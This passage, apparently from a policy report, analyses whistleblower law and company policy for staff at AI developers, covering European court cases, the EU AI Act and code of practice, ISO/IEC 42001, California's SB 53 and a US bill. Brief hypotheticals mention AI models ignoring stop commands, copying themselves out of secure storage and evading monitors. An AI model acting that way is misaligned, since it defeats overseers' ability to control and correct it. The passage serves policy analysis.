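When someone does go public, the most developed legal test in Europe comes from the European Court of Human Rights' *Guja v. Moldova* (2008). Mr Guja worked in the press department of Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office. He gave a newspaper two letters suggesting that the deputy speaker of parliament had put pressure on prosecutors on behalf of four police officers who faced criminal charges. The office dismissed him. The Court had to decide whether the dismissal violated his freedom of expression under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and it considered six criteria:

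1. Other channels. Neither Moldovan law nor the office's own rules provided a way to report wrongdoing. The Prosecutor General had known of the deputy speaker's letter for about six months and had shown no intention of responding. The judges concluded that even going to a newspaper could be justified.
2. The public interest. The letters concerned political interference in criminal justice, which the public had a legitimate interest in knowing about.
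3. Authenticity. Everyone agreed that the letters were genuine.
4. Harm to the employer. The articles may have damaged public confidence in the prosecutors, but the judges thought it more important for the public to know about the pressure on them.
5. Good faith. The judges found no sign that Guja wanted money or had a grudge.
6. The severity of the penalty. The office had chosen the harshest one available, which could frighten other employees into silence.

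Guja won the case and 10,000 euros, but the judgment did not secure his job. His employer later dismissed him again, and in 2018 the Court found a second violation.

The Court examines each criterion, in no fixed order, and then makes an overall judgement, so failing one criterion does not automatically defeat a claim. This approach is fair to unusual cases, but it makes the result hard to predict for someone who has to decide quickly whether to call a journalist.

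### Halet and conduct that breaks no law

The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023) is more useful for AI staff, because the employer was a private company and its conduct was legal. Raphaël Halet worked in Luxembourg for the accountancy firm PwC, which obtained favourable tax treatment for multinational companies. A colleague had already copied 45,000 pages of documents and given them to a journalist. After a television programme reported on some of them, Halet offered the journalist more. In late 2012 he handed over sixteen documents, fourteen of them tax returns, and they later became part of the "LuxLeaks" publications.

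PwC dismissed Halet, and a Luxembourg court convicted him of theft and breach of professional secrecy, among other offences. The appeal judges applied the six criteria and found that the documents contained nothing essential or new, and that the damage to PwC therefore outweighed their value. They fined him 1,000 euros. The colleague who had leaked far more was acquitted of giving documents to the journalist. In 2023 the Court's Grand Chamber, which hears its most important cases, ruled by twelve votes to five that Halet's conviction had violated his freedom of expression.

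The Grand Chamber kept the six criteria but refined several of them. Voorhoof (2023) notes that the court confirmed the internal channel as the best one in principle. But people may go outside directly if the internal channel is unreliable, if they are likely to suffer retaliation, or if the information concerns the very essence of the employer's business. The last exception applied to Halet, because arranging low taxes was PwC's regular business and was legal, so there was no point in alerting his managers to it. The judges accepted that in such cases the outside channel may be the media where necessary.

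They also ranked information by how strongly the public interest favours disclosure. Information about illegal conduct ranks highest, followed by conduct that is legal but "reprehensible", and then by information that only contributes to a public controversy about whether there is any harm. The information need not be new, since a debate can continue for years and people sometimes have to raise the alarm more than once. The public interest can also extend beyond one country, which helps when a report concerns a model used worldwide.

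For AI staff, these two refinements work in opposite directions. A researcher might think the company's whole plan to train ever more powerful models is too dangerous, while its leaders know the risk and have accepted it, and no law forbids the plan. Like Halet, the researcher can argue that an internal report would be pointless. But unless the conduct is reprehensible and not just controversial, the information gets the least weight in the judges' balancing. The judges also described this lowest category mainly in terms of public authorities, and said only that the public interest may in certain cases extend to companies.

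The contractor is in nearly the opposite position. Publishing old test results as if they were current is easy to call reprehensible, so the information should have more weight. But skipping tests is not the company's normal business, and its managers may well want to know about it, so the contractor would need a good reason not to report internally first.

The Grand Chamber also widened the harm that counts against a whistleblower. Judges must now consider all the harm a disclosure causes, including harm to customers and the public, not only harm to the employer. In Halet's case, this meant harm to the reputation of PwC's clients, the public interest in preventing theft and professional secrecy. The public interest in the tax debate still outweighed all of it. If a whistleblower at an AI developer made a disclosure that helped an attacker, they could lose their case because of this wider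 test.

Four of the five dissenting judges argued in a joint opinion that almost anything can spark a public debate, even a politician's bank balance, so the lowest category leaves little of professional secrecy. They added that neither whistleblowers nor prosecutors could know in advance what was allowed. Some commentators wanted the Court to go further. Verfassungsblog's *New Wine in Old Bottles* (2023) welcomed the chance to revise the test but concluded that the Court still fell short. The dissenters are right that the test is vague, but a narrower one might have left Halet with a criminal conviction for showing the public how large companies avoided tax.

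### How far the judgments reach

A judgment binds the country that lost the case. Luxembourg, not PwC, had to pay Halet 15,000 euros in damages and 40,000 euros in costs. The Court expects judges in other member countries to follow its settled case law. Governments must sometimes protect free expression against private employers. An employee whom Google DeepMind fired in London would therefore sue in a British tribunal first. If that failed, they could eventually bring a case against the United Kingdom in Strasbourg. An OpenAI employee in San Francisco could not bring such a case against the United States, because it is not a party to the Convention.

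The European Court of Human Rights also gives the Recommendation a legal influence that it lacks by itself. The Court's *Article 10 Whistle-blowing*, a summary its registry updated in February 2026, records that the judges have used the Recommendation's definition of a whistleblower, although they refuse to adopt a general definition. In Halet's case, they cited the Recommendation for the rule that a person's actual working relationship matters more than their legal status, which would help the contractor. They relied on its commentary to protect people who turn out to be mistaken. In an earlier case, they left open whether a doctor had to try every internal channel first, and referred to the fact that the Recommendation sets no order of channels.

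The Court has not followed the Recommendation completely. It still describes publication as a last resort and examines motives, which the Recommendation makes irrelevant. Where the two differ, anyone in Europe who is about to go public should prepare for the stricter test.

*Aghajanyan v. Armenia* (2024) is fairly close to the situation at an AI developer. A private chemical factory dismissed a senior researcher without notice after the researcher gave a journalist sensitive information about the company. The Court found a violation of Article 10 but did not decide whether the researcher was a whistleblower.

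### The contractor and the newspaper

Suppose the company is in a European country that belongs to the Convention. In one version, it handles the report properly and publishes a correction, but the contractor tells a newspaper the story in April anyway. In the other, the company does nothing, and on 24 March, the day before the launch, the contractor gives the newspaper the two version numbers and one page of the test log. In both versions, the company ends the contract in response.

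| Criterion | The company acted on the report | The company did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Other channels | The internal channel worked, so it is hard to justify going to the press | The contractor tried the internal channel and it failed. A judge may still ask why they did not try a regulator |
| Authenticity | Met. The company has confirmed the facts | Met, if the contractor checked as far as possible that no other team had run the tests |
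| Good faith | Open to doubt. The contractor may want to embarrass a manager | Easier to show, because the contractor went to the company first |
| Public interest | Small. The company has already published a correction | Large. People are using a model that nobody tested for help with biological weapons |
| Harm | Damage to the company's reputation, for little public benefit | Similar damage, which the company could have avoided. Much greater harm if the page reveals how to get dangerous answers from the model |
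| Penalty | Ending the contract is harsh. A warning would be easier to defend | Almost any penalty would discourage others from reporting a danger |

The contractor would probably lose in the first version and win in the second, though some details could change this. In *Gawlik v. Liechtenstein* (2021), a doctor wrongly accused a colleague of euthanasia without checking the evidence as carefully as he could have, and the Court accepted his dismissal. The contractor should therefore ask whether another team ran the tests, if they can do so without giving themselves away. In *Norman v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the Court did not regard a prison officer who had sold information to a journalist as a whistleblower, so the contractor should not take money from the newspaper.

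In a more awkward case between the two versions, the company might reply on 17 March that its experts have considered the matter and think the old results are good enough. It has not ignored the report, but the contractor still believes the public is in danger. A judge would have to decide whether the internal channel had worked properly. Most judges know very little about testing models, so an opinion from an independent expert body would be valuable evidence for whichever side it favoured.

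The contractor would also have to wait a long time for a ruling. Halet handed over his documents in 2012 and won his case in 2023, by which time an AI developer would have replaced the model many times.

### Trade secrets and dangerous information

AI developers have better reasons for secrecy than most employers, because some of what they know could help people kill others. For example, an engineer might publish a model's instructions for growing a dangerous virus to prove that its safeguards are weak. This would prove the point, but it would also give the instructions to everyone who read them, and fixing the model afterwards would not undo that.

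Leaking ordinary trade secrets can be dangerous too. An employee who leaks a training method, even with the aim of making AI safer, might help a competitor with weaker safeguards or a hostile government build a similar model sooner. Outside scrutiny also depends on confidentiality, because a company will show evaluators less if it cannot trust them with unpublished results.

The problem gets worse as the number of employees grows. If each of 2,000 people may decide alone whether to publish a secret, in practice the most alarmed or least careful person decides, even though the other 1,999 may have considered the same facts and rightly kept quiet. A company cannot solve this by hiring sensible people, since one mistake by one of them is enough to make the secret public.

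These arguments are serious, but they mostly apply to publication. The Council of Europe points out that a report inside the working relationship usually breaches no duty of confidentiality. A regulator that can keep secrets also poses little risk. A developer that fears leaks therefore has a strong reason to want competent regulators and a good expert body, because people who have somewhere safe to take a secret are less likely to take it to a newspaper.

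Principle 8 of the Recommendation allows restrictions on whistleblowing only if they are "no more than necessary" and do not defeat the Recommendation's purpose. A developer could justify a rule against publishing instructions for a weapon, but not a rule against revealing anything about its tests. The broader rule would stop the contractor from disclosing two version numbers that are of no use to a competitor or a terrorist. Most public warnings can leave out dangerous details, which an engineer can give to an authority instead.

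A warning without details is less believable, because the company can deny it and the engineer cannot publish the proof. An expert body that had seen the evidence could confirm that the warning was sound without revealing anything more.

Companies also tend to overestimate the damage. PwC's settlement with Halet allowed it to register a mortgage of 10 million euros on his property. The firm had a difficult year after the leaks, according to press reports cited in the judgment, but then increased its turnover and workforce. This only partly answers the concern about leaks from AI developers, because a leaked recipe for a virus could harm people outside the company, and later growth in turnover would not make up for that.

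The argument about 2,000 employees is the hardest to answer, but it also applies to companies. If several developers can each build a dangerous kind of model, the one least worried about the danger will probably release it first. Anyone very concerned about reckless individuals therefore has reason to be concerned about reckless companies too. In both cases, it helps if someone else has to review the decision before it becomes irreversible.

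### National security and legal privilege

Some information about advanced models may concern national security, for example if a developer works for a defence ministry. Principle 5 allows special rules for such information, but not for the people who have it. A government could restrict disclosures about a military model, but it could not remove protection from everyone at the company that built it. A researcher there could still report a danger in the version for ordinary customers under the normal rules. Only the state can create these special rules, so a developer cannot bring its training methods under Principle 5 by describing them as important to national security.

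The Council of Europe gives the Tshwane Principles as a model for this kind of information. A group of 22 organisations and academic centres drafted them, consulted more than 500 experts and issued them in June 2013 after a meeting in Tshwane, South Africa. They would protect public servants, including people who work for intelligence agencies as contractors, if four conditions are met:

1. The information concerns wrongdoing by the government or its contractors.
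2. The person tried to report it first, unless no working body was likely to investigate properly or a report would have created a serious risk of retaliation or destroyed evidence.
3. The person disclosed only as much as was reasonably necessary to reveal the wrongdoing.
4. The person reasonably believed that the public interest in the information outweighed any harm to the public interest from disclosing it.

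Someone who does not meet one of these conditions should still escape punishment if the disclosure did the public more good than harm. If a country punishes people for disclosing classified information, the punishment should be proportionate to the actual damage.

Suppose an engineer at a developer under contract to an intelligence agency discovers that a model sometimes ignores commands to stop, and that managers have hidden this from the agency. The engineer should first report it to the agency or its inspector. If nobody investigates, the engineer could publish that the model ignores the commands, but not what the agency uses it for. These conditions also suit dangerous information unrelated to the state. The last three would make good rules for any AI developer, because they require people to consider the harm a disclosure could do but still allow them to make it.

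Principle 6 deals with professional privilege, such as the confidentiality between lawyers and their clients. A lawyer who learns of a danger from a client and reveals it without consent can still face professional sanctions, unless the law requires the disclosure. The same applies to the lawyer's staff. If the developer asked its lawyers whether it had to correct the safety report, the Recommendation would not protect those lawyers or their assistants if they told a newspaper.

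The contractor could, because they learned about the missing test from the logs and not from a lawyer. A company might try to prevent this by sending all its test results through the legal department and calling them privileged. Its policy should rule that out by stating that a test result does not become privileged just because a lawyer has received a copy.

### Rules for going outside

A developer could put most of this into a single paragraph:

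> You may take any concern this policy covers to a public authority at any time, without telling us. You may also take it to our independent expert panel, whose members we have authorised to receive confidential information. You may make it public if you have reported it to us, to an authority or to the panel, and we have then missed a deadline in this policy or the panel has found that we have not dealt with a serious danger. You need not wait if you reasonably believe that waiting would lead to serious harm, retaliation or the loss of evidence. Whoever you tell, share only what they need to understand the danger. Do not publish anything that would help someone make a weapon, attack a computer system or defeat a safeguard. Give it to an authority or the panel instead. We will not treat anything this paragraph allows as a breach of confidence, and nothing in it limits your legal rights.

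The panel decides whether the company has dealt with the danger, a question that the right to warn letter left open. It will sometimes side with the company, and an employee who then publishes anyway would have only legal protection. In Europe, that might be enough for someone in Halet's position.

Companies may object most to the exception for retaliation, because an employee can always claim to be afraid. Sayidali and colleagues describe how OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders and most of her former colleagues cannot tell who is right, but some of those colleagues might still reasonably conclude that objecting to a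 launch is risky. A company that wants people to try the internal channel first would do well to have someone independent examine such a dismissal and report the findings to staff.

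## Making the promise binding: company pledges, AI codes and statutes

Suppose the company in the contractor's case has adopted every clause drafted so far. Two years later it is losing money, a rival has released a better model, and a new chief executive wants to drop the rule that someone must decide about a reported risk before a launch. If the rule exists only in a policy on the company's website, the chief executive can delete it in an afternoon. The sixth decision should make the rule harder to remove.

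International guidance on AI is the loosest option because it binds nobody. A certificate, or a signature on the European Union's code of practice, gives outsiders something to check. A contract lets staff sue, and a statute applies even to companies that made no promise.

### International guidance on AI

AI soft law mentioned whistleblowers well before the right to warn letter. In April 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which called for due protection for whistleblowers, trade unions and others who report legitimate concerns about an AI system. The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2021, lists whistleblower protection, audits and impact assessments among the ways to hold people accountable for AI.

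Each text deals with the subject in about a sentence, so drafters can't take much from either, but both are more useful in an argument. If a company objects that whistleblowing rules were never meant for AI, its staff can point out that UNESCO's 193 members had endorsed the idea of applying them to AI by 2021, although the United States was not a member at the time.

The Council of Europe could have required whistleblower protection in its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024 and binds the states that ratify it. But none of the convention's articles deals with whistleblowers, even though the Council had adopted the Recommendation ten years earlier. A government could protect AI whistleblowers as part of managing AI risks under the convention, but it does not have to.

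The OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* on 19 February 2026 to explain how companies can apply the OECD Guidelines to AI. In the eleventh of sixteen practical examples under Step 1.2, on internal management systems, the OECD suggests that companies "develop, draw from or adapt existing complaint or whistleblower procedures" so that staff can raise issues about responsible conduct. It adds that the examples are not an exhaustive checklist and that some will not suit every situation. A developer could therefore skip this one and still claim to follow the guidance.

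The example is also narrower than the Guidelines. It mentions only staff, while paragraph A.10 covers anyone who raises concerns. The example also doesn't mention retaliation or anonymity. For this step, the OECD also provides a table of related provisions in other frameworks. The table lists the controls on AI policy and impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, but not its control on reporting concerns. It doesn't include ISO 37002 or the Recommendation.

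TUAC, the trade union committee that advises the OECD, had supported the project from the outset but was disappointed by the result. In *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*, TUAC's general secretary, Veronica Nilsson, objected that the guidance avoids naming specific risks and is "little more than a collection of broadly available information". Unions had wanted concrete recommendations that they could compare with what companies do. TUAC also complained that the guidance ignores collective bargaining and limits workers and other stakeholders to being informed and consulted.

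OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, had lobbied for two years for a stronger text. It made a similar complaint about missing risks but still considered the guidance useful, because the guidance applies all six steps of the OECD's due diligence process to AI and covers suppliers and users as well as developers. OECD Watch advises campaigners to cite it in complaints.

Neither group criticised the whistleblowing example, but their main objection applies to it. The 2026 guidance avoids discussing particular dangers, so an engineer cannot use it to decide whether a weak test environment is worth reporting. A complainant before a National Contact Point would do better to rely on A.9 and A.10 and cite the guidance only to show that governments expect companies to apply those provisions to AI.

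### ISO/IEC 42001 and what a certificate proves

ISO/IEC 42001 is more specific. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is a national edition identical to the international text. Control A.3.3 requires an organisation to have a process for reporting concerns about its role with respect to an AI system, at any stage of the system's life. These concerns need not involve illegal conduct, so the contractor could report the missing test, and an engineer could report a danger in a model that the company keeps for itself.

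The guidance on this control recommends a reporting process that offers confidentiality, anonymity or both, and that the organisation promotes to contractors as well as employees. Qualified people with the power to investigate should run the process and respond within an appropriate time. The guidance also recommends protecting investigators from reprisals, which is sensible because a tester who repeats a test and confirms a problem may be as unpopular as the person who reported it. Finally, it recommends that organisations consider ISO 37002, which ISO intended to help organisations meet the whistleblowing requirements in its other management system standards.

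A certificate proves much less than this suggests. Under ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), the company sets the boundaries of the system that the auditor examines. It may also leave out a control if it justifies the omission in its statement of applicability. Even if it includes A.3.3, it does not have to follow the guidance on anonymity or reprisals, or explain why it hasn't. A company could therefore pass with an email address that only employees know about. The privacy professionals' association IAPP calls the standard "light on detail" in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*.

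Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold certificates for particular services, such as Microsoft's office assistant. That certificate is little evidence of how Microsoft would treat someone who reported a danger in an unreleased model. Anyone relying on a certificate should ask which parts of the company it covers and read the entry for A.3.3 in the statement of applicability.

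Audits would do little to constrain the new chief executive. If the company abolished its reporting channel altogether, the next audit should reveal it. But the standard does not require a decision about the risk before a launch, so the company could delete its own rule requiring one and keep its certificate.

### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, with extra ones for the most advanced models. The code of practice of July 2025 is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security (European Commission, 2025). Companies may also show compliance in other ways (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission could enforce the duties only from 2 August 2026.

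OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter contains the whistleblower terms, so xAI accepted them even though it had scored 0 for disclosing protections against silencing agreements.

The terms come under Measure 8.3, on promoting a "healthy risk culture". According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examples of how companies can do this include periodically informing employees about the whistleblower protection policy and letting them challenge decisions internally. Another example is not retaliating against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks, if the workers have reasonable grounds to believe it. A systemic risk is a large-scale danger from the most capable models and does not have to involve a broken law, so this example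 goes beyond most of the statutes discussed below.

However, these are examples of a healthy culture, not separate duties, so a signatory could argue that its culture is healthy even though one of them is missing. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. If a signatory dismissed a whistleblower, the AI Office could consider this when assessing the company, but the whistleblower could not claim compensation under the code.

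The code could still strengthen the contractor's report. Signatories must carry out a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market, but they need not repeat earlier parts that are "still appropriate". The engineer who reused the old test results would rely on that exception. The contractor would reply that several more weeks of training had made those results outdated. If the contractor is right, the company may have breached the AI Act as well as its own framework, and the Commission can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

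The code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and it may learn this from an internal report. After a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a model copying itself out of secure storage, the company has five days to tell the AI Office. The draft policy above gives the whistleblowing officer five working days to decide whether to investigate, which would be too late. The officer should therefore check every new report for a possible incident on the day it arrives.

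The other side effect is that a security team could easily classify a whistleblower as an "insider threat". The code requires protection against these threats, which its glossary defines as hostile operations, giving "disgruntled employees" as one example. The company's security rules should state that making a report under the whistleblowing policy is not a hostile act, and that nobody may use monitoring data to find out who made one.

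In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter named whistleblower protection as a legal gap that the chapter left open, and asked the AI Office to open a dedicated reporting channel. The office did so less than five months later. The experts had also made the harder request that whistleblowers who used the channel have the same rights as people who report to national authorities, including clear rules on trade secrets and going public.

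### Putting the promise in a contract

A company that wants to bind itself more firmly can put its whistleblowing policy into its contracts with staff. Employers often reserve the right to change their policies at any time, or state that a policy creates no contractual rights. An employee who relied on such a policy would have a hard time in court. The company could replace that wording with something like this:

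> Our whistleblowing policy is part of your contract, and you can enforce it after you leave. We may change it only if our independent directors agree and we publish the change, with our reasons, three months before it takes effect. A change that reduces your protection will not apply to anything you reported or learned before it takes effect. If we break the policy, you may take us to court or to arbitration. We will pay your reasonable legal costs if you win. People who work for our suppliers and evaluators may enforce the policy as if they worked for us.

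The new chief executive would now have to persuade the independent directors and then wait three months, by which time the launch would probably be over. Outsiders would also see the notice, and a company's attempt to weaken its whistleblowing policy just before an important release would give them reason to worry about that release.

This makes lawsuits more likely, as the company's lawyers may object, but a promise that nobody can enforce is hardly worth making. The sentence about changes limits the risk, because the company can still correct a rule that works badly. Arbitration has to be the employee's choice because it usually takes place in private. A company that could insist on it could keep every dispute about a dangerous model out of the public record.

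Local employment law may limit what the parties to a contract can agree, and a company that goes bankrupt may be unable to pay. The least careful developers are also the least likely to offer such a contract.

### The EU directive

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the act. The directive covers current and former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers' staff and shareholders. It also covers their relatives and colleagues who might suffer retaliation. Organisations with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, but people may go straight to an authority.

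The directive also protects people who go public if any one of three conditions is met: they reported to an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time, they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or a report to an authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success. This comes closer to the fourth demand in the right to warn letter than anything in American law.

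The directive is weaker on anonymity, because it lets each member state decide whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports. But someone who reports anonymously and is later identified is still protected.

The directive's main limit is that it protects only reports of breaches, which include conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules without technically breaking them. The contractor could probably rely on the act's duty to evaluate the most advanced models. But if a company has followed every rule, an employee who thinks its model is too dangerous to release probably could not rely on the directive.

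### California's SB 53

California takes nearly the opposite approach, covering some lawful risks but protecting fewer people. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that this could include most employees whose work relates to AI safety, or only a small team, so the courts may have to decide.

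The danger must also fit the act's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over a billion dollars of damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify. A large cyberattack in which a person directed the model would not qualify either. An engineer who saw a model evade its monitors would need to estimate casualties before knowing whether the law applied.

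Reporting a broken rule is easier, because any employee may report that a developer has violated SB 53, for example by failing to follow its own safety framework. But the contractor could not, because California's whistleblower law covers only employees. According to the California State Assembly, legislators removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections during its passage. This omission is serious because AI developers often hire outside people to test their models.

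Covered employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone with the right authority inside the company. The act does not protect reports to a newspaper or to METR. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the whistleblower every month, and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except anyone accused in them. Good faith is enough to use this channel, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause to believe what is reported. A careless but honest employee could therefore use the channel correctly and still be dismissed for it if the company identified them.

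The remedies are stronger. If an employee shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, the developer must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This test is harder on employers than Principle 25 of the Recommendation, although the employee also has to prove more at the start. A judge can order interim relief if shown reasonable cause, and must consider whether the dismissal would deter other staff from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order.

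The fines are badly out of proportion. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework, but the fine for retaliation is at most $10,000. A large developer has annual revenue of more than $500 million, so $10,000 is less than 0.002% of it. Lawsuits by employees, who can also recover their legal fees, are a greater deterrent. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also criticizes the law.

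But a developer can use the $1 million penalty to bind itself. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it ensures that staff follow its safety processes. If the company included its whistleblowing rules there, breaking them could violate the law, and any employee could report the violation to the attorney general. The company would also have to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. This works only for rules connected with catastrophic risk, and only the attorney general can seek the penalty, but it would give the new chief executive another reason not to change the rules.

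The act applies only to developers that have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI knew of only two, OpenAI and xAI, and considered only OpenAI a large developer. More companies may have crossed the threshold since. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports it has reviewed from covered employees, which should show whether anyone is using the law. Because federal law takes precedence over SB 53, Congress could override it without replacing it.

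### The proposal in Congress

The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill several of these gaps. Senator Grassley, who had questioned OpenAI about its contracts, introduced the bill in May 2025 with senators from both parties. It would protect employees and independent contractors who report a breach of federal law, a security lapse that could let someone steal AI technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

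Unlike SB 53, the bill sets no minimum number of deaths, but it keeps the "substantial and specific" test, which is hard to apply to forecasts. People could report to their managers, to regulators or to Congress, and employers could not make them sign away their rights. The bill would not protect someone who went to the press.

The table compares these instruments.

| Instrument | Who can enforce it | Lawful risk | Contractors | Anonymity | Public disclosure |
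|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD guidance, 2026 | Nobody | Yes, broadly | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An auditor, within the certificate's scope | Yes | Yes, in the guidance | Confidentiality, anonymity or both, in the guidance | No |
| EU code of practice | The AI Office, indirectly | Yes, if systemic | Not clearly | No clear rule | Protects mainly reports to authorities |
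| EU directive and AI Act | Courts and national authorities | Mostly no | Yes | Each state decides | Yes, on certain grounds |
| SB 53 | The employee and the state | Only above a catastrophic threshold, for covered employees | No | Yes, inside large developers | No |
| Proposed federal act | The employee, if it passes | Yes, if substantial and specific | Yes | No special channel | Congress, but not the press |

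### Which rules came from the whistleblowing standards

The Recommendation's influence on AI law is easiest to trace in Europe. The directive's preamble names the Recommendation as a source, the AI Act applies the directive to AI, and the code of practice states that Measure 8.3 does not affect companies' duties under the directive. A principle that ministers adopted in Strasbourg in 2014 can therefore apply to an AI developer through binding law.

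ISO/IEC 42001 refers to ISO 37002 by name, and the OECD's 2026 guidance applies the OECD's own Guidelines. Because each organisation was drawing on its own work, these references do not prove that AI specialists sought out whistleblowing standards.

The American texts draw on domestic sources. The legislative findings in California's SB 53 cite the state's own expert report on frontier AI, and the bill's remedies come from existing state labour law. The federal bill follows earlier American statutes for other industries. The American rules on the burden of proof and interim relief closely resemble Principles 25 and 26, but American employment lawyers had used similar rules for years. Lawmakers on both sides of the Atlantic knew that employers hide their motives and that court cases are slow.

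SB 53 does leave an opening for the international whistleblowing standards, because it requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards. If a company lists several security standards, an employee or campaigner could reasonably ask why it left out ISO 37002.

### Whether to start with promises or laws

Supporters of soft law argue that it is faster than legislation, works across borders and can adapt to new technology.

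The argument about speed holds for companies but is doubtful for international bodies. OpenAI reversed its policy on vested shares six days after Vox revealed it, while full protection for people who report infringements of the AI Act began more than five years after the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. But the Council of Europe took four years to produce the Recommendation, and the OECD took more than two years after revising its Guidelines to publish AI guidance, which contains a single example about whistleblowing.

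A better argument for soft law is its reach. SB 53 protects only people whose employment comes under Californian law, so colleagues in London or Zurich who work on the same model would have to rely on other rules. *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance*, an article on the OECD's AI website, says that all OECD members, 17 partner governments and the EU back the guidance. A company can also apply one policy to all its staff, which is simpler for them than working out which country's law covers them.

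A flexible standard is also better suited to unforeseen problems. The control in ISO/IEC 42001 covers any concern about a company's role with an AI system, so it needs no amendment when a model does something new. California's legislators had to guess in 2025 which kinds of catastrophe would matter. The state's technology department reviews each year which models and developers the act covers, but it can only recommend changes.

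The argument against relying on promises is that they are most likely to fail when people most need them. A company loses little by promising to listen until a report threatens a launch worth billions of dollars. At that point, the executives who interpret the promise are often those with the most to lose from keeping it. Careless companies may also promise nothing. California's legislators gave a similar reason for SB 53, finding that not all developers reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public.

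Companies can also use voluntary promises as an argument against legislation. Anthropic joined the lobbying against some whistleblower laws but supported SB 53. A company that intends to keep its promises has a good reason to want a law, since it would impose the same costs on less careful competitors.

Statutes can also be weak. A researcher with $2 million in shares would probably benefit more from a contract protecting those shares than from a statute with a maximum penalty of $10,000. But researchers at companies without such contracts would have only the statute, which is a strong argument for improving it.

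A developer should therefore put its promise into contracts now, without waiting for a legislature. Legislators can also act now, taking most of what they need from existing texts: the EU's list of people to protect and its grounds for going public, California's interim relief and monthly updates, and the federal bill's coverage of dangers that break no law, with no minimum number of deaths. They would still have to set a fine large enough to matter to a frontier developer.

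## Judging an AI developer's arrangement against the standards

The seventh decision is how to tell whether a reporting arrangement works. A company's directors can read the case files or test the arrangement by submitting a made-up report. Journalists, investors and engineers considering a job offer usually have only what the company has published, and most AI developers have published very little.

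### Twelve questions for an outsider

The questions below come mainly from the Council of Europe's Recommendation and the clauses of ISO 37002, and partly from the G20. The Council wrote its principles for governments, so the questions ask whether a company already does what a law based on those principles would require.

| Question | Standard | Met (2 points) | Partly met (1 point) | Not met (0 points) |
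|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. May people report serious lawful risks and breaches of the safety framework? | Principle 2; ISO 37002, 3.8 | Both | One of them, or only imminent dangers | Only breaches of the law |
| 2. Does protection cover contractors and former staff? | Principles 3 and 4; ISO 37002, 3.9 | Both | One of them, or both only in some countries | Only current employees |
| 3. Do the company's agreements give way to a report? | Principle 11 | Yes, including for justified public disclosures | Only for internal reports and reports to authorities | Agreements can block a report to an authority |
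| 4. Does the company forbid retaliation and punish it? | Principle 21; ISO 37002, 8.4.3 | The ban covers subtle retaliation and has stated penalties | A general ban | The ban leaves out common forms |
| 5. Does it protect people who make a reasonable mistake? | Principle 22; ISO 37002, 3.9 | Yes | Only if their motives are good | People need proof |
| 6. Does it keep names confidential and let anonymous whistleblowers exchange messages with it? | Principle 18; G20 Principle 5; ISO 37002, 7.5.5 | Both | One of them | Neither |
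| 7. Can people report executives directly to independent directors? | ISO 37002, 5.1.1 | Yes | Someone else may pass the report on | Executives control every channel |
| 8. Will independent and competent people investigate promptly? | Principle 19; ISO 37002, 8.4.1 | Yes, for every serious report | Only for some kinds, or with doubtful independence | Management must approve each investigation |
| 9. Will the whistleblower hear the outcome by a fixed date? | Principle 20; ISO 37002, 8.5 | Yes, for every kind of report | Only for some kinds, or with no date | The company promises no answer |
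| 10. May people go to an authority at any time? | Principles 14 and 17 | Yes, with any concern | Only with some concerns | They must ask or report internally first |
| 11. Does the company ever protect public disclosure? | Principles 14 and 24 | Yes, on stated conditions | Only where the law requires it | Never |
| 12. Does it measure how well the system works? | ISO 37002, 9.1.2 | Yes, and it publishes results | It describes the measures but gives no results | It admits that it does not |

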